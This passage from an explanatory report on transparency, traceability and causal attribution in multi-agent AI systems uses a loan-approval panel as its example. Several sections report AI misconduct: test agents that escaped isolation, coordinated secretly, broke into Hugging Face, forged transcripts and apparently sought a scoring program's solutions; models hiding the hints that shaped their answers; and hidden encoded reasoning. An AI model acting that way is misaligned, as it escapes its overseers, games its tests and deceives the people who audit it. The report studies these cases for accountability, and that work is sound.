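> Two of the three agents would have refused this loan. B found a mismatch in the registry number, and C excluded overtime pay. Nobody has resolved either objection. The number should be checked with the land registry before the money is released.

All three are accurate, but none could replace the others. The applicant has little use for the date the bank adopted its voting rule, and the auditor cannot assess the rule from the applicant's letter. The bank also has a reason not to tell applicants exactly how agent B detects forged deeds, since forgers could use the details to avoid detection.

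Writing the explanation can also expose a weak rule. If the bank had refused this applicant by counting votes on the conclusion, it would have had to admit in an honest letter that most of the checks favoured the applicant on each of the two points.

### What builders want to see

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, asked 13 people who build multi-agent systems what they mean by transparency. All worked at one large, unnamed technology company, and each had built a prototype or a working tool out of several language-model agents. Eight had technical roles, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had roles such as product manager or designer. The researchers recorded nine hours of interviews, labelled the answers with 89 codes and grouped the codes into themes.

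The interviewees did not agree on what transparency means. One wanted to see what an agent knows at every moment, because the agent could take in corrupted information. Another wanted products to list what they cannot do. Some suggested showing the agents' exchanges as a group chat or a flow diagram. An interviewee concerned with compliance wanted to trace how agents used data, while another thought it was too early to offer transparency to ordinary users.

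Naik and colleagues sort these wishes by audience into transparency for developers, for users and for governance. The three can conflict, because details that help a developer find a bug may overwhelm a user, and a summary simple enough for a user may omit what an auditor needs. Naik and colleagues also distinguish proactive transparency, which developers build in from the start, from reactive transparency, which they add after something goes wrong. One interviewee said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when a system behaves unexpectedly.

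Another interviewee raised the dilemma in the title. Businesses need transparency to trust a multi-agent system over the long term and build it into their operations. But early on, potential customers mainly want proof that the system works, so builders have little reason to spend money on transparency. Customers demand it later, when their business already depends on the system.

By then some of the information may be gone. If the bank's engineers stored only final decisions during the first year, nobody can recover the dissenting answers from that year. The bank could avoid this by saving each agent's answers and the aggregation rule from the first day and leaving the more expensive work on diagrams and dashboards until later.

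The study is small, and all its participants worked for the same company. They were builders who also used their own tools, so their answers don't show what a loan applicant or a bank regulator would want. The study did not test whether any of the suggested features helps people understand a system. Naik and colleagues recommend further research in finance, health care and law, where mistakes would have more serious consequences.

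### Coordination transparency

In the journal *AI & Society*, Jeremiah Bohr (2026) argues that governance frameworks designed for human decision-making fail when outcomes emerge from coordination among machines. He uses the term "governance illusion" for cases where an interface makes a person appear to be in control while the agents coordinate in ways that nobody can effectively interrupt. He thinks applying human-centred tools to distributed coordination is a category error.

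He proposes "coordination transparency", which focuses on the interactions between agents rather than explanations of individual outputs. It has four components: interaction logging, live coordination monitoring, intervention hooks (points where someone can step in) and boundary conditions. The bank could apply them by recording the messages between the orchestrator and the three agents, tracking how often the panel approves a loan over two objections, pausing payments if that rate jumps, and barring the agents from contacting one another directly.

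The naming-game experiments support Bohr's argument, because the Llama 3.1 agents' bias towards one letter appeared only as they interacted. Explaining any single agent's choice would not have revealed the bias.

The argument fits the loan panel less well, because the panel's result depends on a rule that a person chose and that ordinary documentation would reveal. The applicant also needs reasons for one decision, which a chart of coordination patterns across thousands of loans doesn't provide.

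Live monitoring has practical problems too. Agents can act faster than people can read, so the bank would probably have to use another program to watch them, and someone would have to understand its alarms. Companies also have a limited view of other companies' agents, as Reid and colleagues describe, and this would restrict what the bank can monitor unless its contracts with the three providers gave it more access.

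A defender of Bohr could answer that nobody has to read every message, because a monitor can track a few totals, boundary conditions can work automatically, and the logs provide the material for explaining individual decisions. This answer is convincing, but it means that coordination transparency supplements individual explanations rather than replacing them. Two of the four components, the hooks and the boundaries, are also forms of control, which means they can be used to stop agents and not only to see what they are doing.

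### Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

The explanations of the loan decision rely partly on the reasons the agents gave. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that shaped the answer.

A common way to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful is to ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned this less than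 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. In 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its result in Anthropic's study. Young thinks the likely reasons for the difference include more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

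How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type: 79.4% of cases for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for an expert's opinion and 35.5% for a claim about their own earlier answer. Agents in a debate face similar influences when they see their own previous answers and the opinions of others, so their stated reasons may be least reliable in that setting.

A bank that buys agents from other companies may not receive their chains of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. In 0.5%, only the visible answer mentioned it. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword matching. Still, a provider that passes on only the final answer could easily remove the most useful evidence.

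Agents also receive much of their information from tools and other agents rather than directly from users. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by giving 15 models identical text revealing a user's preference, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Every model was less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when the preference came from the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

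Gema and colleagues also calculated how often models followed a preference without recording that decision in their reasoning. If *f* is the share of answers that follow the preference, and *v* is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision, the unrecorded share is *f*(1 − *v*). For example, if half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 40% of those cases, 30% of all answers follow it without a record. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the user's message and the tool. The experiment used scripted tool calls and no messages from other agents, so it is only indirect evidence about multi-agent systems.

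*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found undisclosed influences in leading commercial models. In one experiment, coding agents graded answers that all came from the same model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores when the label named a more capable model, and mostly gave no sign that they had used the labels. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. The biases in the study were often small, and the researchers invented the tasks. Even so, an orchestrator that combines free-text advice could favour an agent because of its maker's reputation, so the bank would do well to hide the makers' names from it.

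### The case for stated reasoning

Hint tests may make chains of thought look worse than they are. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because any short account of a model's computation leaves something out. They sampled many responses to each question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, this chance approached 90% for one model when the hint was a professor's opinion. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers.

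Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could affect the answer through the chain of thought even when the text never mentioned the hint. These findings are a good reason not to dismiss chains of thought as irrelevant to the answer. The findings are less helpful to the loan applicant, because the bank sends one explanation of a decision rather than sixteen.

Another way to judge explanations is by whether they help someone predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that each tested model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions but left the rest wrong.

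An explanation can be useful to a reviewer without being completely faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates the link between a model's internal computation and its written reasoning from the link between that reasoning and the person or program that monitors it. A reviewer of an agent must also check whether its actions match its reasoning.

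The bank should therefore treat an agent's reasons as claims to test. Asking for a new explanation months later is a poor test because the request can itself change a model's decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The bank should keep the reasons each agent gave at the time and rerun some cases with one detail changed. If agent B gave a mismatched registry number as its reason for rejecting the collateral, but still rejects it once the number matches, that reason was wrong or incomplete. Models can give different answers to the same input, so the bank would need to repeat each test several times.

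### Messages that people cannot read

Agents could communicate through numerical data that no person can interpret directly, or through text that looks ordinary but carries an additional meaning. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text in ways human readers cannot interpret. This work shows that hidden communication is possible, but it does not show that it is common among commercial agents.

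The bank can reduce the risk by requiring a fixed format. Each loan agent could return only a yes or no on each condition, plus a reason chosen from a list. This leaves little room for hidden content, but it may exclude an unusual reason that a loan officer should know. The requirement covers only messages that reach the bank, so if agent B is itself a group of agents inside its provider's system, the bank would still not see how they communicate.

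### More disclosure and better scrutiny

Giving reviewers more information does not always help them find mistakes. Gema and colleagues had two models look for signs that other models had adopted a user's preference, with and without access to those models' chain of thought. Access helped the older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, whether the preference came from the user or a tool. It detectably helped the newer GPT-5.6-Luna only when the preference came from the user.

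People can have similar difficulties. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The problem could be greater for joint decisions by several agents, which are more complex than price estimates.

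Disclosure can also change how the agents behave. Woodgate and colleagues warn that agents with more information about one another may pursue their own aims more effectively and produce a worse overall result, and competitors' agents could use that information to collude. The bank should therefore decide separately what to show people and what to show other agents.

The bank can test its explanations on the people who will use them. It could put a wrong income figure in a sample letter and count how many applicants notice, or give auditors a hundred decisions, including five that broke the voting rule, and count how many of the five they find. If adding each agent's full reasoning doesn't improve these results, it isn't helping those readers, even if an engineer still needs it.

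## Tracing interactions between agents after the fact

An auditor who reviews the loan months later depends on the records the bank and the three providers kept while their agents were working. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct a decision from such records, is harder when several companies each hold part of the record, and harder still when agents communicate in ways nobody planned.

### Records, explanations and causes

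A decision can be traceable without being transparent if its records are too long for anyone to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how researchers used about 1,300 agent transcripts to study the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They contained most of what the agents had done, but no person could read them all. Conversely, if the bank sends the applicant a clear and honest letter but deletes the agents' messages, the decision is transparent to the applicant but not traceable, because the auditor cannot check the letter against the messages.

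A trace shows the order of events, but not which events caused the outcome. In the approved loan, agent B's vote to accept the income decided that condition, because A voted yes and C voted no, but its vote to reject the collateral changed nothing, because A and C both voted yes. Both of B's votes appear in the trace in a single message. To see that only one mattered, someone has to ask what would have happened if B had voted differently. The same problem applies to programs that automatically search logs for faults, and they can use only what the logs contain.

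### What a usable trace contains

An investigator needs to know which agent took each action, so every agent needs an identifier that lasts as long as the records do. The label "Agent B" is too vague if the provider runs fifty copies of the agent and replaced the underlying model in June. The trace should include the provider, the version and the copy.

Every message about the loan should also carry the same task identifier, whichever company sends it. A web standard called Trace Context does this for ordinary software by passing one identifier for the whole task and another for the preceding step. But the standard lets a company start a new identifier when a request enters its network, which protects it from some attacks but breaks the trace at the boundary between companies.

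Each message needs a link to the earlier messages it depended on, because timestamps alone don't show whether one agent saw another's answer. If agent C answered six seconds after agent B, C may have seen B's answer or worked independently. The bank needs to know which, since votes are more informative when they are independent.

For each action, the trace should record on whose behalf the agent acted and what it had permission to do. It should also include the rules in force, with the versions of the aggregation rule and the agents' instructions. If the bank changes its voting rule in June, the auditor must still be able to check a loan from May against the rule that applied then.

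Nobody should be able to alter the trace unnoticed. A common safeguard is a hash, a short code that a program computes from some data and that changes if the data changes. The program computes each entry's hash *hᵢ* from the entry's contents *eᵢ* and the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

If someone edits the third entry in the log, its hash no longer matches its contents. Correcting that hash would break the link to the fourth entry, so they would have to recompute every later hash too. A company that controls the whole log could do this, so it should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider, such as its auditor. This method can detect changes to entries already in the log, but not entries that were false from the start or events that no program recorded.

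### The loan decision as a trace

Suppose agent B uses a title-search agent, D, run by a fourth company, to look up the deed. A short trace of task L-2041 could look like this:

| Entry | Time | Agent | Depends on | Permission | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:00 | Orchestrator | – | Process applications | Sends the application to A, B and C |
| 2 | 10:02:08 | A | 1 | Assess application | Income: yes. Collateral: yes |
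| 3 | 10:02:09 | B | 1 | Assess application, search land registry | Asks D to look up the deed |
| 4 | 10:02:13 | D | 3 | Search land registry | Reports that the registry number does not match |
| 5 | 10:02:15 | B | 1, 4 | Assess application | Income: yes. Collateral: no |
| 6 | 10:02:21 | C | 1 | Assess application | Income: no, without overtime. Collateral: yes |
| 7 | 10:02:22 | Orchestrator | 2, 5, 6 | Apply voting rule of 3 March | Both conditions pass by two to one; approves the loan |

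Without the links between companies, each one keeps only its own records under its own reference numbers. The bank knows that it sent out an application and received three answers. B's provider has a record of job 7731, in which its agent consulted D. D's company has a record of search 90118, which found a mismatch.

The bank can still reproduce the vote and show that it followed its own rule. It can no longer confirm that D looked up this applicant's deed, so it cannot tell whether B's objection concerned the right property. If the bank had sent a corrected deed at 10:02:05, nobody could say which version B had judged. The bank also cannot find out whether A and C consulted D too, in which case their votes on the collateral would share a source. D's company cannot show who authorised the search.

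Investigators could try to match the records by time. Suppose B's provider handles one application per second for all its customers, and its clock can differ from the bank's by up to five seconds in either direction. About ten applications could then match the bank's record. If the same is true of D's company, there are about a hundred possible chains from the bank to D. The applicant's name would narrow the search, but only if every company had stored it, and storing it that widely is a problem for privacy.

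### The SARC attribution record

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a working paper on controlling agents while they run, proposes attaching an attribution record to every entry in a trace. The record has six fields:

α = ⟨**P**, planner, executor, tool, auth, *C*ₑᵥₐₗ⟩

**P** is the chain from the original principal through each agent. The planner is the agent that chose the action, and the executor is the agent that used the tool. The last two fields give the authority under which the executor acted and the constraints that the system checked, with the results. For the title search, the record would be:

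- **Chain:** bank, orchestrator, agent B, agent D
- **Planner:** agent B
- **Executor:** agent D
- **Tool:** land registry search
- **Authority:** search the land registry
- **Constraints checked:** search only the property named in the application (passed)

The authority field contains only the permissions that everyone in the chain has. If *pᵢ* is the member of the chain at depth *i*, the authority at depth *k* is

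authₖ = authority(*p*₀) ∩ authority(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(*pₖ*)

Suppose the orchestrator may read applications, search the land registry and release payments. B may read applications and search the land registry, and D may search the land registry and the register of companies. The only permission all three share is to search the land registry, so D may not use its access to the register of companies for this task. Each delegation keeps or reduces the permissions available for the task. If the agents share no permission, the system stops the task.

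Besanson stores the trace as a tree, in which B's work branches from the orchestrator's request and D's from B's. The tree is meant to prevent what he calls attribution dilution, where each action in a long chain can still be attributed to an agent but its connection to the original principal is hard to see. If the orchestrator recorded only that "agent B rejected the collateral", the bank's records would omit D.

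A program can then compare the trace with the declared rules, without needing access to the AI models or their prompts. It looks for applicable rules that the system did not check or checked at the wrong point, responses that differ from the declared ones, and actions without valid authority. The number of comparisons grows with the number of entries multiplied by the number of rules, so a million entries and twenty rules require about twenty million comparisons.

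The evidence for the design is limited. Besanson ran a simulated purchasing task 50 times, with 1,000 orders per run, and his checking program found no discrepancies in SARC's traces. The same project produced both the traces and the checker, so this mainly shows that they were consistent with each other. A trace can also match its rules perfectly even if the rules are bad. Besanson leaves open how to govern markets where the other agents are outside the company's trust boundary, and how to stop an attacker from lengthening a chain to obscure where it began.

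He also says the record provides non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can be held to an action they did not authorise. The six fields alone cannot guarantee this, because a company could enter someone else's name. Each company would also have to sign its own entries cryptographically.

### Identifying agents across companies

A chain of names helps only if other companies can find out who is behind each name. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a proposal from a workshop in August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. A principal would register its agent with a third-party registry and receive a pseudonymous identifier for it. Like a car's number plate, the identifier would reveal little to a stranger, but an injured party could ask the registry to trace it to a legally responsible person or company.

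The registry could also hold a profile of the agent that lists its underlying models, test results, provider and principal, what it may do, and who approved those permissions. Counterparties would decide how much to check based on the risk. The bank might check only that A has an identifier before accepting a test message from it, but demand proof of authority before sending it a tax return. A neutral third party could keep the sensitive data and release it through a legal process if the agent caused harm.

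Agents are harder to identify than cars or people because their owners can copy, split or merge them. Hadfield and colleagues want an identity system that records an agent's lineage and works whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. The bank would then know that copy 17 of agent B judged the deed, and that the provider made that copy from a version with a known fault.

The proposal calls its identifiers "pairwise". In existing login standards, a pairwise identifier is different for each counterparty, which stops companies from combining their data about a customer. If agent identifiers work the same way, the bank and D's company will know agent B by different identifiers, and only the registry will be able to match them. Criminals are also unlikely to register honestly. The system would therefore help most with companies that want to be traceable, unless banks, cloud services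 and other gatekeepers refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

Standards bodies are working on parts of the problem. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre proposed a demonstration project built on existing standards, and asked how companies could make logs tamper-proof and link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. The paper created no obligations and concentrated on agents within an enterprise, where they are easiest to identify.

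An existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, provides a format for recording delegation. When a program asks for access, its token can name the principal, the program now acting and the programs that acted before it. A token for the title search could name the bank as principal and D, B and the orchestrator as actors. Companies would still have to agree to use this format and to store the information in the tokens.

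### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but some found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July in its technical report of 26 August.

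At first, each company had only part of the record. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The following day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said its investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

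OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through a few details that happened to appear in both companies' records. A registered agent ID could have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner if the agents had presented it. Until early July, many of OpenAI's test workloads also shared one credential by design, so a login record alone could not show which agent had acted.

OpenAI had relevant records weeks before the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Staff investigated again on 5 July, after heavy use by agents caused an outage. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes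 several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Staff already had evidence of the message board and let the test continue, so better logs would not have been enough.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They worked mainly from a copy of the agents' main message board and from transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files, which the researchers combined into more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen for signs of intrusion, and later 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the board. Some transcripts were in both sets.

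The researchers reconstructed events by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Both estimates required comparing the board with the transcripts. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

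The researchers could not read so much material themselves, so they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to have agents running its GPT-5.6 Sol model analyse it. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but could not rule it out, and they suspected that its summaries were too charitable to the agents in the attack.

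The investigation found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The board began on 8 July with a request for help from an agent whose task was impossible to solve in the intended way. The next day, a second agent with the same task and a larger computing budget took over much of the coordination. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with this coordinator, some through other agents.

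The agents chose their own names, and the first agent and the coordinator both used names beginning with "PHASEONE", after their task. The researchers thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and discovered only on their third visit that it usually referred to the coordinator.

Other points remained uncertain. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers easily spotted these small tests, but they might have missed a better forgery. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained enough access to change it, although METR thinks significant changes are unlikely. Nobody could explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July.

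The records also did not settle the agents' motive. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs the attackers had left on a rented computer environment. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gives a similar account, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. METR's view has the advantage of drawing on the agents' written reasoning, though such reasoning can omit what shaped an action.

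OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. A full investigation that covered such root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

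### The consolidated audit trail

American securities regulators had a similar problem after the crash of 6 May 2010. They needed almost five months to publish a full account of a few minutes of trading. Exchanges and brokers kept separate records in different formats, and the records often did not identify the customer behind an order. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a consolidated audit trail covering shares and options.

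Brokers and exchanges must report each time an order is created, transferred to another firm, changed, cancelled or traded. Reports are due by eight o'clock the next morning. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of NIST's official time. Firms can use their own order numbers, because both firms report a transfer with matching details, which the central database uses to join the reports into a chain. If the details don't match, the firms must correct their reports within days.

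The system took much longer and cost far more than planned. The operators replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting only in 2020. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the central database to cost $36.5 million to $55 million a year to run. The initial budget for 2025 was almost $250 million. That year, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's cost-sharing arrangement, partly because the commission had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The SEC also stopped requiring firms to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth, and began a wider review of the system. The trail has kept running during these disputes.

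The loan panel could borrow the order-linking method without building a central database. The bank and B's provider would each record both companies' reference numbers whenever they exchanged a message, and an investigator would join the records only if something went wrong. This would be much cheaper, but it would fail if one company lost or deleted its records. It also works only where companies have agreed to it, because no authority can impose duties on agents in open environments the way the SEC can on every broker and exchange in its market.

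Agents are also harder to trace than orders because they exchange free text, while orders have a small number of standard events. A reporting format is easy to define for "transfer order" but not for "agent C reconsidered after reading B's objection", although recording the two messages and the link between them would be a good start.

### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires some of the records that a trace needs, but it does not specify a trace across several companies. The July 2026 amendment changed when the duties for high-risk systems begin:

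| Duty | Who has it | Requirement | Start for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Provider | The system must be able to record relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| Retention | Provider and deployer | Each must keep the logs it controls for at least six months; financial institutions keep them under financial-services rules | 2 December 2027 |
| Incident reporting | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner for some incidents | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 |

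The high-risk requirements begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It is less clear when incident reporting begins. The article requiring it was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendment does not appear to have moved that date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

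The logging duty covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not require a shared task identifier or links between companies' messages. The six-month minimum is also short for a loan that may last 25 years. If B's provider deletes its logs after six months and the bank keeps its own for longer, the auditor will have a complete record of the vote but none of the title search. The bank's contracts should therefore set one retention period for all the companies.

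Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The reporting deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a critical-infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach. A wrongly approved loan would not normally count as a serious incident, but a lending system that unlawfully discriminated against applicants might.

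In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the European Commission's draft guidelines on incident reporting assume that one system causes an incident through a single event. Their counterexamples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, without any explicit coordination. They also object that the draft offers no structured way for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report what they have seen.

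The Act is somewhat broader than this criticism suggests. Its definition covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", and a provider must report once a causal link is reasonably likely. But the criticism convincingly questions who would notice a multi-agent incident. Suppose the loan panel discriminates only because of how the orchestrator combines three agents' answers. Each provider could test its own agent, find nothing wrong and conclude that it has nothing to report.

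Of the four companies in the original panel, only the bank sees all three agents' answers. If it identified a serious incident, the Act would require it, as a deployer, to inform "the provider" (singular, although the bank has three) and then the authorities.

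## Working out which agents caused an outcome

When a multi-agent system causes harm, the companies behind the agents will probably disagree about whose agent caused it. To settle the dispute, they need both a trace and causal attribution, meaning a finding about which agents, people or design choices caused the outcome.

### The but-for test

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a case in which this test fails. An arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. The fire would still have happened if only one of them had occurred, so by this test neither caused it.

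A unanimous loan panel creates the same problem. Suppose agents A, B and C all accept a forged deed. If any one of them had rejected it, the other two would have outvoted it, so each agent's provider could truthfully say that the bank would have made the loan anyway.

In Halpern's other example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later without her throw. Something similar could happen if the bank's orchestrator saved time by closing the vote on the collateral once two agents had accepted it. If A and C accept the deed and B's acceptance arrives a second too late, B is in Billy's position. If A had rejected the deed, the orchestrator would have waited for B and reached the same result.

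### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl, also a computer scientist, dealt with both problems by applying the but-for test in altered circumstances. An investigator lists the relevant variables, such as each agent's answer and the bank's decision, and how each depends on the others. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some permitted change to the other variables. The match is a cause because the fire would have depended on it if there had been no lightning. Each agent that accepted the forged deed is a cause because its answer would have been decisive if one of the others had rejected the deed.

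Without limits on the permitted changes, Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because whether the bottle broke would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl exclude his throw by adding a variable for whether his rock hit the bottle. It did not, and if the investigator holds that fact fixed, his throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks. For the loan panel, the corresponding fact is whether the orchestrator counted B's answer, so the trace needs to show which answers the orchestrator counted.

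The definition has changed several times. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes letting investigators hold other variables only at their actual values. Under this version, the match and the lightning are each part of a single joint cause of the fire. Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, but he proved that an event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions.

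Some lawyers prefer the NESS test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any two acceptances of the forged deed form such a set, so all three agents are causes. Halpern objects that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient". In one of his examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, which would wrongly make Claire's act a cause. Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, because she dies either way.

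### Degrees of responsibility

Under these definitions, an event either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a measure of how close an event came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the event decisive. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. After an 11 to 0 win, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. For the unanimous panel that accepted the forged deed, *k* is 1 and each agent has degree 1/2.

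These degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to less than 2 in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a whole and cannot be used directly to divide a bill.

Degrees of responsibility also shrink as the number of agents grows. If any one of 700 agents could have carried out an attack alone and all of them did, each would have degree 1/700. A company could therefore make each of its agents look less responsible by running more copies. Halpern discusses a variant of the election that suggests a remedy. One voter controls a block of eight votes and another controls a block of three, and both back the winner. If neither block can be split, only the eight-vote block is a cause. If the eight-vote block could have been split, the three-vote block is also a cause, with degree 1/2. By the same logic, an investigator should treat eight copies of one model as a single block if the same flaw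 would affect them all.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given their beliefs. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

Suppose A's provider expects B and C each to accept a certain deed 80% of the time, independently. If A accepts it, there is a 64% chance that B and C both accept it too, which gives A a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and a 32% chance that exactly one of them does, which gives A a degree of 1. A's degree of blame for the panel accepting the deed is therefore 0.64 × 1/2 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.64. A court might replace what the provider expected with what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern's measures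 leave out intentions and the available alternatives, so they don't determine who is morally responsible.

### Who caused the approved loan

In the original loan decision, the bank took a vote on each condition, and both conditions passed by two to one. Changing one fact at a time shows which ones mattered:

| Change | Votes that income suffices | Votes that collateral is genuine | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
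| None | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Granted |
| A rejects the income | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | Refused |
| B rejects the income | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | Refused |
| C rejects the collateral | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Refused |
| B accepts the collateral | 2 to 1 | 3 to 0 | Granted |
| The bank counts votes on the conclusion | – | – | Refused |

A, B and C are each a but-for cause of the loan, with degree of responsibility 1, even though B and C would both have refused it. Being a cause does not by itself make anyone accountable, and B may well have been right about both the income and the collateral.

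The choice of aggregation rule is also a but-for cause with degree 1. Under a vote on the conclusion, B and C would have been causes of the refusal, but A would not.

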